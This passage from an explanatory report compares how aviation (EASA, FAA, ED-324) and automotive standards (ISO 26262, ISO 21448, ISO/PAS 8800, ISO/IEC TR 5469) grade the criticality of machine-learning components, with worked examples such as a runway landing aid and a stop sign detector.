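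EASA is more likely to expect such a layer as the AI level and the criticality of the function increase. The layer can make up only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, so it cannot excuse a missing safety assessment, for instance. The protective functions also go through the safety assessment, which may require them to be sufficiently independent of the ML component.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) gives some idea of how much a project might rely on its architecture. The developers built an ML sign classifier to DAL C and compared their evidence with DO-178C and DO-330, a companion standard for software tools. They left out the objectives that Level C shares with Level D, as well as planning, source code and other areas where ML makes little difference. They met 14 of the 23 remaining objectives directly. For four objectives on testing executable code, they tested the neural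 network model instead. They justified the last five on the grounds that the surrounding system limits the effects of a mistake.

So more than a fifth of the objectives in the comparison depended on the design around the model. That is reasonable if that design catches the model's mistakes. But it means that "developed to Level C" may describe a different balance of evidence for an ML component than for ordinary software.

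### The levels that EASA will not yet accept

EASA will at first reject any application whose ML component contains an item at IDAL A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, or AL 1, 2 or 3. It cites limited operational experience with the guidance and the lack of an accepted way to satisfy some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The top two columns of its table therefore describe work that no applicant can yet submit. EASA intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

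DAL C, SWAL 2 and AL 3 share a column in the table and have the same graded objectives, yet EASA accepts only DAL C. An ML component for a cockpit could therefore be admissible while one for a control tower was not, even with identical evidence. EASA's note does not explain this difference. The limit admits the two lowest grades in the table on each scale, which are DAL C and D, SWAL 3 and 4, and AL 4 and 5. EASA may have counted up from the bottom of each scale, or it may have wanted more caution in air traffic management, where one system can affect many aircraft.

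Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the opening as even narrower, allowing only supervised learning done offline. However, Issue 02 also contains objectives for unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data.

EASA also rules out any reduction of the assurance level for items inside an ML component. In conventional design, engineers can sometimes meet a high level by combining independent elements that are each developed to a lower level. Suppose a Level C ML component has a neural network and a conventional program that rejects implausible results. Under EASA's rule, the network must still meet Level C, so the developer cannot build it to Level D and rely on the program to catch its mistakes.

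The FAA has taken a similar approach in a real project. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, wanted to use a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The function is only DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network and its ODD, the origin of the training data, the training process and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed, in a document the FAA calls an issue paper, how this evidence would show compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network was not held to a lower standard for being just one software part of a larger system.

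In Issue 02, EASA asks applicants who use an off-the-shelf model to analyse the functions that the system will not use and prepare to deactivate them. A developer can do this for an image detector that recognises 80 kinds of object when the aircraft needs only one. It is much harder for a large language model, because nobody can list everything it can do. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's 2026 draft would allow off-the-shelf models, including language models, but only under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation.

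### A landing aid, step by step

One of EASA's use cases is a visual landing guidance system, which it studied with the company Daedalean. A camera photographs the view ahead and conventional code prepares the image. A model identifies the runway and draws a box around it, and a tracking and filtering algorithm processes the result. The system helps the pilot acquire and analyse information but does not suggest what to do, so EASA places it at Level 1A in the use-case table of its earlier draft of Issue 02.

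The applicant first narrows the objectives by AI level, and at level 1A can set aside every objective that starts at 1B or above. EASA also thought existing human-factors guidance might be enough to show compliance on explainability at this level.

The assurance level depends on the safety assessment. Suppose the pilot can see the runway and has other instruments, and the engineers judge misleading guidance to be a major failure condition. The function is then DAL C, the highest level EASA will accept for ML, and the applicant follows the third column of the table. The model has to meet Level C even if the filter smooths out sudden jumps in the runway's apparent position, which may well hide many of the model's mistakes.

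The applicant next defines the ODD, perhaps by distance, approach angle, light, weather and type of runway. If the ODD includes snow, the check under DM-08 should show whether the data include enough snow-covered runways. For LM-11, the developer might retrain the model without images from a few airports and see how much its outputs change. For LM-13, the developer would test the model with rain on the lens and with the sun low over the runway.

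The generalisation bound needs care because successive video images are not independent. Suppose the test data are 360,000 images from 200 approaches, each filmed for a minute at 30 images per second. If the images were all independent, the measured error rate would be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true one, by the same formula as before. But if the images from one approach are so alike that each approach amounts to a single trial, the margin is almost 10 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between, and the applicant would have to argue where. Filming more approaches would reduce it much more than filming at a higher frame rate.

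After training, the developer converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer. The conversion may round the model's numbers, which can change its output in borderline cases. EASA's objectives therefore include rechecking performance, stability and robustness on the converted model (IMP-08 to IMP-10) and confirming that the conversion did not degrade it (IMP-06). For each objective, the applicant checks the DAL C column to see whether it applies and whether a second person must verify the result.

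Now suppose the manufacturer connects the same model to the autopilot, so that the aircraft follows the guidance down to the runway in cloud. The AI level rises to at least 2A. If wrong guidance could now cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, the DAL rises to B or A, and EASA would reject the application even if the developer had met every Level C objective.

### From concept paper to draft rules

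In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness to respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The public had three months to comment.

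According to Halldale, EASA wrote general requirements that do not depend on a particular technology, rather than amending each sector's rules separately. EASA's plans keep grading by both criticality and autonomy level, with an initial limit on criticality. A common set of specifications has to work with DALs in an aircraft and SWALs in a control centre, so the mismatch between the columns and the limit will matter more once the rules apply to both.

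AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes EASA's hope that the proposal will encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". In practice, the limit on criticality also confines the first projects to areas where a mistake does less harm, and regulators can then see which objectives produce useful evidence.

The specifications would probably have less legal force than a regulation. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) reports from a 2025 EASA event that the agency planned to begin with soft law. As of September 2026, EASA had not adopted the proposal. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA meanwhile handles applicants case by case, through special conditions and certification review items that draw on the concept paper.

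### The standard that is meant to fill in the detail

Regulators usually set the aim and leave much of the method to industry standards such as DO-178C. The planned standard for ML is ED-324, which the American body SAE International will publish as ARP6983. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the European standards body, has been developing it, and the committee's members include regulators.

The SAE International and EUROCAE committee presented the seventh draft of *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) to the FAA. Under the draft, engineers would still do the usual functional hazard assessment, and the effect of a failure on safety would determine which objectives they had to meet and which documents they had to produce. The draft covers models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards. It does not cover security or human factors.

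The highest levels in the draft are DAL C, SWAL 2 and AL 3, the same levels as in the third column of EASA's table. The standard matches EASA's limit for airborne components but not for ground components. A developer of a SWAL 2 component could follow the finished standard fully, and EASA would still not accept the application. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could not agree on guidance for IDAL A or B.

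De Cacqueray and colleagues tried the process on an imaginary military project, in which a camera on a tanker aircraft helps locate the aircraft about to refuel. A safety assessment assigns DAL D to the ML component. The specification states this level in a single line, which says the component must follow the requirements for DAL D, and gives the required accuracy separately. Another requirement says the component's effects on safety must be no worse than minor. This is odd because the component's developer cannot guarantee it, since the severity of a mistake depends on what the rest of the aircraft does with the output.

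Most of the effort goes into turning operating conditions into data. The component has to work in clear and cloudy weather, so the paper defines four lighting conditions (sunny and cloudy, morning and afternoon) and requires each to supply a quarter of the images. This helps expose the model to every condition, but the failure rate in testing can then differ from the rate in service. Suppose the model misses 5% of aircraft on sunny mornings and 1% at other times. It misses 2% on the balanced test set, but would miss 3.4% in service if 60% of refuelling took place on sunny mornings. To get the failure rate in service, a developer would have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs, as in Pai's formula.

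The FAA's main doubt about the draft concerns this sort of gap between process and result. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the agency finds too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on evaluating the model that they deliver. The FAA would rather have applicants write requirements for six characteristics and then show that the deployed system meets them:

- the precision of the model on the modelling data;
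- its behaviour inside and outside the ODD;
- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its output;
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- the completeness of the data.

Several of these overlap with EASA's objectives: sensitivity is close to LM-12, and completeness of the data to DM-08. At higher criticality, a standard made of graded objectives requires more activities and more independent checks, whereas an approach based on characteristics could require a lower expected error or a higher confidence. The committee describes its draft as performance-based, with safety in ML depending on performance thresholds and accepted error. Yet on the same slide it states that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This fits conventional software better than a detector that will always miss a few aircraft, unless "correct" means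 "within its permitted error rate".

EASA's reservations are mostly practical. It wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic management, to keep its full technical scope, and to reflect the experience of a wide range of companies. It also worried that the text would arrive too late to support its rules, and the delays since then support that concern. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The worked use cases that would show developers how to apply it are targeted for June 2027.

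### A score in place of a list

Both EASA and the committee use lists of objectives. For Level D systems, *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score instead. It classifies a system by its criticality, its EASA AI level and the complexity of its model. Linear models have complexity 1, decision trees 2 and neural networks 3. The paper's example, a detector of military and civilian vehicles for surveillance aircraft, is classified as Level D, AI level 2A and complexity 3.

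The classification sets the weights for four processes: development, verification and validation, quality assurance, and configuration management. An evaluator scores each process, partly with automated checks, and adds the weighted scores for a total out of 100. A total of 80 or more counts as strong assurance, and anything below 60 as insufficient.

The third basis has some merit, because an engineer can read a small decision tree from top to bottom and cannot do that with a neural network. But the scale is coarse, because it puts a network with five inputs, whose properties a solver can prove, in the same class as a large image detector.

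Adding up the scores is a bigger problem. If the four processes had equal weights, a system with three perfect scores and a 40 for verification would get 85 and count as strongly assured. In the vehicle example, the evaluators found that the detector performed worse with noise, that users struggled to interpret it in fast-changing scenes, and that the developers had no structured procedure for updates after certification. A total would show these problems only as lost points. Under EASA's scheme, an applicant who falls short on a required learning assurance objective must address that shortfall, if necessary by adding protection against it. A score could still help track a model's condition over time, which is one of the paper's aims.

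### Lowering the level when a system prevents accidents

Every scheme so far grades a component by the harm it could do, and certification has traditionally given no credit for the harm a component prevents. EASA's 2026 draft, still listed as "Proposed Issue 3", would change this for some AI systems. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls the idea "net safety benefit". If an applicant demonstrates that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance level by one.

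The concession would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and it could not take a system below a defined minimum. A dedicated EASA governance board would judge each case.

Too much rigor can reduce safety when the alternative is to have no aid at all. In a hypothetical example, crews without a landing aid have 10 serious incidents per million approaches. An aid developed to Level C prevents six of them and causes 0.5 new ones, which leaves 4.5. A Level D version also prevents six but causes one new incident, which leaves 5. If the Level C version costs so much that only a quarter of operators install it, the average across all operators is about 8.6, compared with 5 if every operator installs the Level D version. EASA made a related point in September 2026, when it told Asia-Pacific authorities that some AI applications enable safety improvements that conventional methods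 could not achieve.

The weakness in this argument is the difference between 0.5 and 1. Nobody knows how many more incidents result from developing a component to Level D instead of Level C, because assurance levels are grades of effort and aren't tied to failure rates. A governance board could estimate the benefit of an aid fairly well and still have little idea how much safety it was giving up. The board would also have to compare the Level D version with the best realistic alternative. If operators would have bought the Level C version anyway, lowering the level only makes them less safe.

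The proposal is in tension with a commitment in the same paper to the Asia-Pacific authorities that the introduction of AI "cannot lower safety expectations". EASA could fairly reply that its expectation concerns the safety of the whole operation, which improves, but that argument applies equally to a conventional warning system that prevents accidents. If the benefit justifies a lower assurance level, it is hard to see why only AI should qualify.

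The concession could also affect which systems EASA admits. Issue 02 excludes a component that would normally need Level B, but a one-level reduction would move it to Level C, which Issue 02 allows. If EASA keeps that limit and applies it after the reduction, the board's decision would admit systems that EASA now considers too critical for ML. If EASA applies the limit first, the concession would only reduce the work for systems it already accepts, for example by moving a Level C system to Level D.

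Evidence of a benefit might come from "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data to build up service experience. For the landing aid, engineers could compare its output with what the crews did and count the bad approaches it would have flagged. They could not learn from this how crews would behave when using the aid. Some pilots might come to rely on it and look out of the window less. The aid's mistakes would then do more harm than the original safety assessment assumed, which is a reason to raise the assurance level.

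## How do automotive integrity levels reach an ML component?

EASA grades criticality and autonomy on separate scales, while carmakers use a single grade, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Autonomy affects the ASIL only by changing whether anyone can prevent the harm when a system fails. The grade comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

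### From a hazard to an ASIL

Engineers derive ASILs early, using the hazard analysis and risk assessment in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). They describe a hazard at the level of the whole vehicle, such as a failure to brake for a pedestrian, and combine it with each driving situation in which it could occur. They then rate each combination on three scales. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, reproduces these scales.

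| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
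| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The classes have rough numerical boundaries. Exposure is E4 if the vehicle spends more than 10% of its operating time in the situation. In *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) write that controllability can be rated C2 if 90–99% of drivers would avert the harm, and C3 if fewer than 90% would.

Adding the three class numbers reproduces all 36 cells of ISO's lookup table. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is "QM", for quality management, meaning the company's ordinary quality processes are enough. A hazard with a zero on any scale also needs no ASIL. Adding works reasonably well because each step up in exposure or controllability class represents a roughly tenfold increase, so adding class numbers resembles multiplying probabilities.

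Suppose a car is travelling through a town at 50 km/h when a pedestrian crosses ahead. The ML component that detects people misses the pedestrian, and the car does not brake. A collision at that speed can kill, so severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their time on streets with pedestrians, so exposure is E4. The ASIL now depends on the driver:

- If the driver is driving and the component only supports emergency braking, almost every driver would brake anyway. An analyst could justify C1, which gives ASIL B.
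- If the car normally brakes by itself and a few supervising drivers in every hundred would react too late, C2 gives ASIL C.
- If nobody is watching the road, C3 gives ASIL D.

The ASIL also depends on how narrowly the analyst describes the situation. Pedestrians rarely step out from behind a van at dusk in the rain, so an analyst might rate that situation E2, which would reduce the driverless car's ASIL from D to B. ISO 26262 requires situations to be broad enough not to lower the ASIL inappropriately, and the hazard takes the highest ASIL it receives in any situation. The lane centering study used 48 situations, which varied the speed, road type, driver's manoeuvre and presence of pedestrians.

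In aviation, severity alone sets the DAL, but a potentially fatal hazard in a car can have a low ASIL, or none, if the situation is rare or drivers can easily cope. The ASIL therefore depends on where the vehicle goes. Becker and colleagues point out in the bus study that crossing railway tracks may be rare for vehicles in general but happens on every trip for a bus whose route includes a crossing. They found no guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate such cases and used national averages. Pai's failure probability similarly changed with the weather at the airport.

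Engineers restate each hazard as a safety goal with the same ASIL, then divide the goal into requirements for individual parts. The lane centering study has five safety goals and 47 functional safety requirements. Each requirement normally inherits the ASIL of its goal, although engineers can sometimes lower it by splitting the requirement between independent elements (decomposition). An ML component therefore gets its ASIL from the requirements that engineers assign to it.

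### Autonomy as a loss of control

The best-known grades for automated cars are the six levels in SAE International's recommended practice J3016. At Level 0, the driver does all the sustained driving. At Levels 1 and 2, the system steers, controls the speed or does both, while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no person within the conditions it was designed for, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) also sorts technologies by the driver's role, from features that leave the driver's responsibilities largely unchanged to vehicles that drive without human intervention.

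An SAE level does not set an ASIL because the level does not measure how much harm a failure would do. A Level 4 shuttle at walking pace may well be less dangerous than a Level 2 car on a motorway. The lane centering study shows how the two scales relate by rating the same five hazards at each level of automation.

| Hazard | Level 1 | Level 2, driver engaged | Level 2, driver not engaged | Levels 3–5 |
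|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, so the car leaves its lane | B | B | D | D |
| Too much steering, so the car leaves its lane | D | D | D | D |
| Unexpected loss of lane centering | B | B | D | D |
| Improper handover between driver and system | B | B | D | D (at Levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take over) |
| Interference with other vehicle systems | B | B | D | D |

Severity and exposure are the same whoever is steering, so the rise from ASIL B to ASIL D comes from controllability. Too much steering is rated ASIL D in every column, presumably because a sudden swerve leaves even an attentive driver too little time to react.

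Level 2 has two columns because Becker and colleagues doubted that drivers always supervise as the design assumes, and they cite several reports of misuse. In one study, distracted drivers needed about 0.7 seconds to begin steering after a warning. Other studies suggest that drivers can take about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 130 km/h, the car covers 25 metres in 0.7 seconds and 360 metres in 10 seconds.

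This gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep drivers engaged, since doing so moves four of the five hazards from ASIL D to ASIL B. But the lower grade depends on how reliably the car keeps them engaged. A camera might check that the driver is looking at the road, and it may well rely on an ML component too. If it wrongly reports an attentive driver, the car is back in the situation that called for ASIL D.

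Above Level 2, more autonomy no longer raises the ASIL. Controllability cannot be rated worse than C3, so a car that alerts a person to take over can have the same grade as one with no controls for a driver. EASA would place these systems at different AI levels, with different expectations about the people involved. ISO 26262 accounts for the effect of autonomy on risk but does not separately list what a driver needs from a system that shares the driving.

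The edition of ISO 26262 in force during the lane centering study also gave no clear guidance on how to rate controllability for automated vehicles. Some Level 4 and 5 designs have no steering wheel or pedals, and no rule required another system that could compensate for a failure of lane centering. Becker and colleagues therefore assumed C3 at both levels. This is cautious, because the definition of controllability includes what passengers and people outside the vehicle can do. An analyst might defend a better rating than C3 for a shuttle moving at 5 km/h, because a pedestrian can step away from it.

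The bus study covered Level 0 to 2 systems on city buses, which drive among more pedestrians and cyclists than cars do and can injure them more badly. Trained professional drivers largely offset the higher exposure and severity in the ratings, and no system exceeded ASIL C. Unwanted acceleration was rated ASIL C for adaptive cruise control, where it could drive the bus into a pedestrian at more than 30 mph, but only ASIL A for a low-speed parking system. Becker and colleagues warn that the offset may disappear at Levels 4 and 5. In the table, removing the driver from an S3, E4, C2 hazard raises it from ASIL C to D, even if the automation is just as reliable.

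### Methods that assume a written program

Once a software requirement has an ASIL, developers choose methods from the tables in Part 6 of ISO 26262. The tables list each method as highly recommended, recommended, or without a recommendation for or against it at each ASIL. For unit testing, for example, the standard highly recommends statement coverage at ASIL A and B, branch coverage from B upwards, and, at D, the strict condition coverage that DO-178C requires at Level A. It also highly recommends an informal walk-through at ASIL A and a more formal inspection from B upwards. The tables are more flexible than DO-178C's objectives because developers may use another method if they justify it.

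As in aviation, numerical failure targets apply mainly to hardware. At ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. Part 6 sets no equivalent target for software.

The tables suit programs that people write in small units, each with its own specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which adopts the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, explains that the behaviour of ML functions depends more on data than on a specification. Developers therefore need additional measures against systematic failures. Some functional safety standards forbid AI.

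Coverage and tracing fit trained models badly in cars for the same reasons as in aircraft. Part 6's methods for choosing test cases also fit them badly. One method divides the inputs into equivalence classes, whose members the program should treat alike, and tests a few from each. This works for a speed limiter, where 60 and 61 km/h follow the same path through the code. But two photographs of a pedestrian may look equivalent to a tester, and a network could still recognise one and miss the other because of a patterned coat. Another method tests values on either side of a boundary. A programmer knows that the speed limiter's boundary is at 120 km/h, but nobody knows in advance which of millions of possible pixel patterns mark a network's boundary between a pedestrian and a bush.

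Error guessing, in which experienced people suggest inputs likely to cause errors, transfers much better. A tester doesn't need to understand a network's weights to suspect that it will have trouble detecting a child behind a parked car.

It is also unclear what counts as a software unit in a neural network. A developer could treat the whole network as one unit, but it would be far larger than the units the tables were written for. The developer could instead treat each layer as a unit. A layer's arithmetic is easy to test, but the layer has no separate purpose that a requirement could describe.

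### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, so it leaves out many of the mistakes people worry about in ML. For example, a network may mistake a person pushing a bicycle for a road sign, and the car may hit that person, even though the camera, the computer and the software all work as designed.

A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It concerns what Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, calls "functional insufficiencies". These can be in the specification, as when nobody required the car to recognise people in wheelchairs, or in the performance, as when the detector cannot recognise them at night. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, consider the standard particularly relevant to systems that use sensors and AI, because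 their surroundings are unpredictable and nobody can fully specify the driving task.

Under ISO 21448, which does not assign ASILs, developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and gather evidence that the vehicle stays within that limit. For example, a company might require its vehicles to hit no more pedestrians per million kilometres than competent human drivers do.

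A missed pedestrian can fall under either standard, depending on the cause. If a memory fault corrupts the network's weights, ISO 26262 and the ASIL apply. If the weights are as training produced them and the network is still wrong, ISO 21448 applies. An ASIL does not limit how many of these ordinary mistakes a model may make. The boundary is not always clear in practice, because a bug in the training software is a systematic fault, but its effects may look like ordinary mistakes.

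### What ISO/PAS 8800 does with the inherited ASIL

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full international standard requires.

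Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers do this at vehicle level under the other standards, so the ML component's developer starts with safety requirements that may already have ASILs. The developer's first major task is to turn them into requirements that a model can meet. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes many of the rules for this. Each refined requirement must trace either to something the component received from outside, such as a safety requirement or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of an insufficiency.

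For the pedestrian detector, a required detection rate at 40 metres would trace to the vehicle's need to stop in time. A requirement to perform equally well on people in dark clothing would trace to a likely cause of missed detections. Within the model, each requirement traces to a measured property rather than to lines of code. The developer must justify the refined requirements and report any part of the input space where the component fails to meet them. The vehicle's engineers can then add another sensor or restrict where the function operates.

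Only some wrong outputs are dangerous. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one video frame may do no harm if it finds the pedestrian in the next, but if it misses the same person for two seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on classifying errors by their safety impact, and developers must take sufficient measures to reduce the risk from what it calls "contributing" AI errors. They can change the architecture, for example by adding a radar, or change how they develop the model. Developers therefore consider the criticality of individual kinds of error as well as that of the whole function, which the ASIL covers.

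The developer then builds an assurance argument, which links the claim that the component is acceptably safe to supporting evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 gives both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments a role. For example, a developer might report a miss rate of 1% on test images, then argue on largely qualitative grounds that those images resemble the roads where the car will drive.

ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on evaluating the argument. ISO's August 2024 draft includes examples of how to increase confidence in an argument's assumptions, inferences and evidence. Each of these can fail separately. For example, the test images and the inference from them may be sound, while the assumption that the car never drives in snow is false.

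According to Chen and colleagues, a popular type of diagram for safety arguments shows an argument's structure but gives limited guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and teams sometimes draw one to document decisions they have already made. Assurance 2.0 tries to counter this by adding "defeaters", explicit objections that the developer must either answer or accept as remaining risks.

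### Does ISO/PAS 8800 grade ML methods by ASIL?

ISO/PAS 8800 appears to leave the rigor of ML work to the assurance argument, without grading any ML method by ASIL. ISO explains in the introduction that it was "not possible" to give detailed process or product requirements because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. The document instead sets out principles for a project-specific assurance argument. No heading in its table of contents mentions ASILs, and none of the requirements Hawkins quotes depends on one.

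The introduction and contents list are free, but the full 172-page document costs 227 Swiss francs from ISO. Annex C could still contain some grading, since it compares ISO 26262 with the needs of ML and adapts Part 6, which contains the graded tables. But the annex is informative, so developers could depart from any grades in it and still conform.

The inherited ASIL therefore affects the software that runs the network differently from the trained model. The software still has to satisfy ISO 26262, and ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly requires this for hardware faults and conventional systematic faults. The software needs stricter tests at ASIL D than at ASIL B. For the trained model, a developer can respond to a higher ASIL by lowering the permitted miss rate, adding test data or choosing a more sceptical reviewer, but there is no published rule for how much more is enough.

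This flexibility avoids the problems of a fixed table, which could require methods that do little for a particular model and could become outdated before the next edition. But companies can have very different ideas of a convincing argument, so one company's case for ASIL D could be weaker than another's for ASIL B. EASA's graded objectives don't guarantee a good model, but they give an assessor a minimum to insist on. An automotive assessor has to judge the argument more or less from first principles, while knowing the model far less well than the company that wrote it.

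### A stop sign detector in numbers

Hawkins's use case, published by the British Standards Institution, gives some idea of what such an argument contains. In it, an ML component finds and labels traffic signs in video from a self-driving vehicle's camera, and another component selects the vehicle's response. The use case covers the model's mistakes and assumes that developers handle hardware and conventional software faults elsewhere.

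The numbers start with the vehicle. An analysis in line with ISO 26262 sets how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs it will encounter gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but if the vehicle passed 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and could miss one, the limit would be 0.2%. The engineers then consider the camera's frame rate, the vehicle's speed and its braking distance on a bad road, and arrive at three safety requirements for the component:

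- It must detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames where one exists within 80 metres.
- It must not report a stop sign where there is none, apparently in more than 99% of frames, though the wording is ambiguous.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 95% figure does not limit how often the detector can miss any one sign. At 50 km/h, the vehicle covers 80 metres in just under six seconds. At 30 frames per second, that is about 170 frames, of which the detector may miss eight or nine. Scattered misses are harmless, but a detector that recognises 19 signs perfectly and misses the twentieth in every frame also scores 95%, and the vehicle might drive straight past that sign. A limit on missed frames for each sign would rule this out. The requirement on false detections also depends on the rest of the vehicle. An error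 in 1% of frames would produce a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, so the vehicle has to wait for several detections before it brakes.

For training, Hawkins combines the three requirements into one measure, mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds more signs, raises fewer false alarms and draws its boxes more accurately. The component must reach an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. A single measure makes models easier to compare, but two models with the same mAP can make different mistakes. For example, one may miss more signs but raise fewer false alarms. Hawkins therefore asks for a justification that an mAP of 0.90 satisfies all three safety requirements.

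The detector must also maintain that score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. That makes 1,728 combinations. The data set has about 52,000 images, or roughly 30 per combination. With 43 classes of sign, this averages less than one image per class in each combination. Some combinations cannot occur, but under the data requirements the set must include samples of every one that can. The developers found too few images of heavy rain, for example, and added synthetic ones.

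Other steps rely on judgement. The images came from German roads but the requirements refer to British signs, so the developers removed signs that do not apply in Britain. The images were also taken with a different camera from the vehicle's, but it had the same resolution and comparable performance. The developers started from a network that had worked on an autonomous truck, trained many candidate models, and chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms.

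People outside the development team created the verification data and included difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Testers added artificial haze to images, and the chosen model kept an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

The stated aim was for the component to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. A haze level of 0.5 does not show this unless people are tested on the same images or the haze scale is related to human vision in some other way. If the evidence fell short, one option Hawkins gives is to restrict the vehicle to fog no denser than a set limit.

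The use case goes all the way from a vehicle hazard to a verified model without stating an ASIL. Hawkins describes a single pass through the process and does not claim to cover every requirement, so the omission does not mean that a real project could ignore the ASIL. But a developer could not learn from the use case whether 95% is enough for ASIL B or too low for ASIL D.

### Grading by technology and use

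ISO/IEC TR 5469, which applies to all industries, classifies AI by how well existing safety standards fit the technology and by how the system uses it. It has three technology classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology entirely under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, nobody knows of suitable methods.

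The usage level describes the AI's role:

| Usage level | Where the AI is used | Can the function make automated decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system | Yes |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, for example in diagnostics | No |
| B1 | Only in developing the system | Yes |
| B2 | Only in developing the system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | Not specified |
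| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Not specified |

A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes would be A1. Its conventional software libraries could be Class I, while its deep learning model would more likely be Class II or III. The report's classes thus distinguish technologies within one component that need different treatment, which a single ASIL for the whole component does not do.

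The distinction between A1 and A2 resembles EASA's interest in authority, since it depends on whether the system can decide automatically. But neither axis measures criticality, so a developer would still need an ASIL or a similar grade to know how serious a failure would be. The scheme also gives little detail for Class II, where ML developers most need it. Every usage level from A1 to C has the same entry, an "appropriate set of requirements", which developers work out from existing risk reduction concepts and the rest of the report.

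The classes help developers decide when not to proceed. If a developer can't identify methods that would make a Class III component safe enough, extra effort on ordinary methods does not solve the problem. A new verification method could also move a network from Class III to Class II without any change to the network itself.

ISO/PAS 8800 draws on the report's general framework but does not explicitly use its classes or usage levels. According to ISO, the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 corresponds to usage levels A1, A2 and C.

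A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is due to succeed the report. Work on *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* formally began in May 2024. According to the project notice in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, this part will contain requirements, and developers will use it alongside existing functional safety standards. The notice does not mention technology classes or usage levels. The comment period for a draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

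### The revision of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, fourteen months after publishing it. ISO first planned to divide the document into further publicly available specifications, but abandoned *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* in March. On 7 October 2026, it registered two projects for full international standards in their place. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements that do not depend on the technology or application.

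Both projects are at an early stage, so the 2024 document is still current. Later parts could refine the general requirements for particular methods, including ML, and would be the natural place for ASIL-graded ML methods if the committee wanted them. ISO 26262 is also under revision. Work on *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* was registered in October 2024, and the committee could use the revision to clarify how engineers should rate controllability when a car has no driver.

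## Can an ML component serve a function of the highest criticality?

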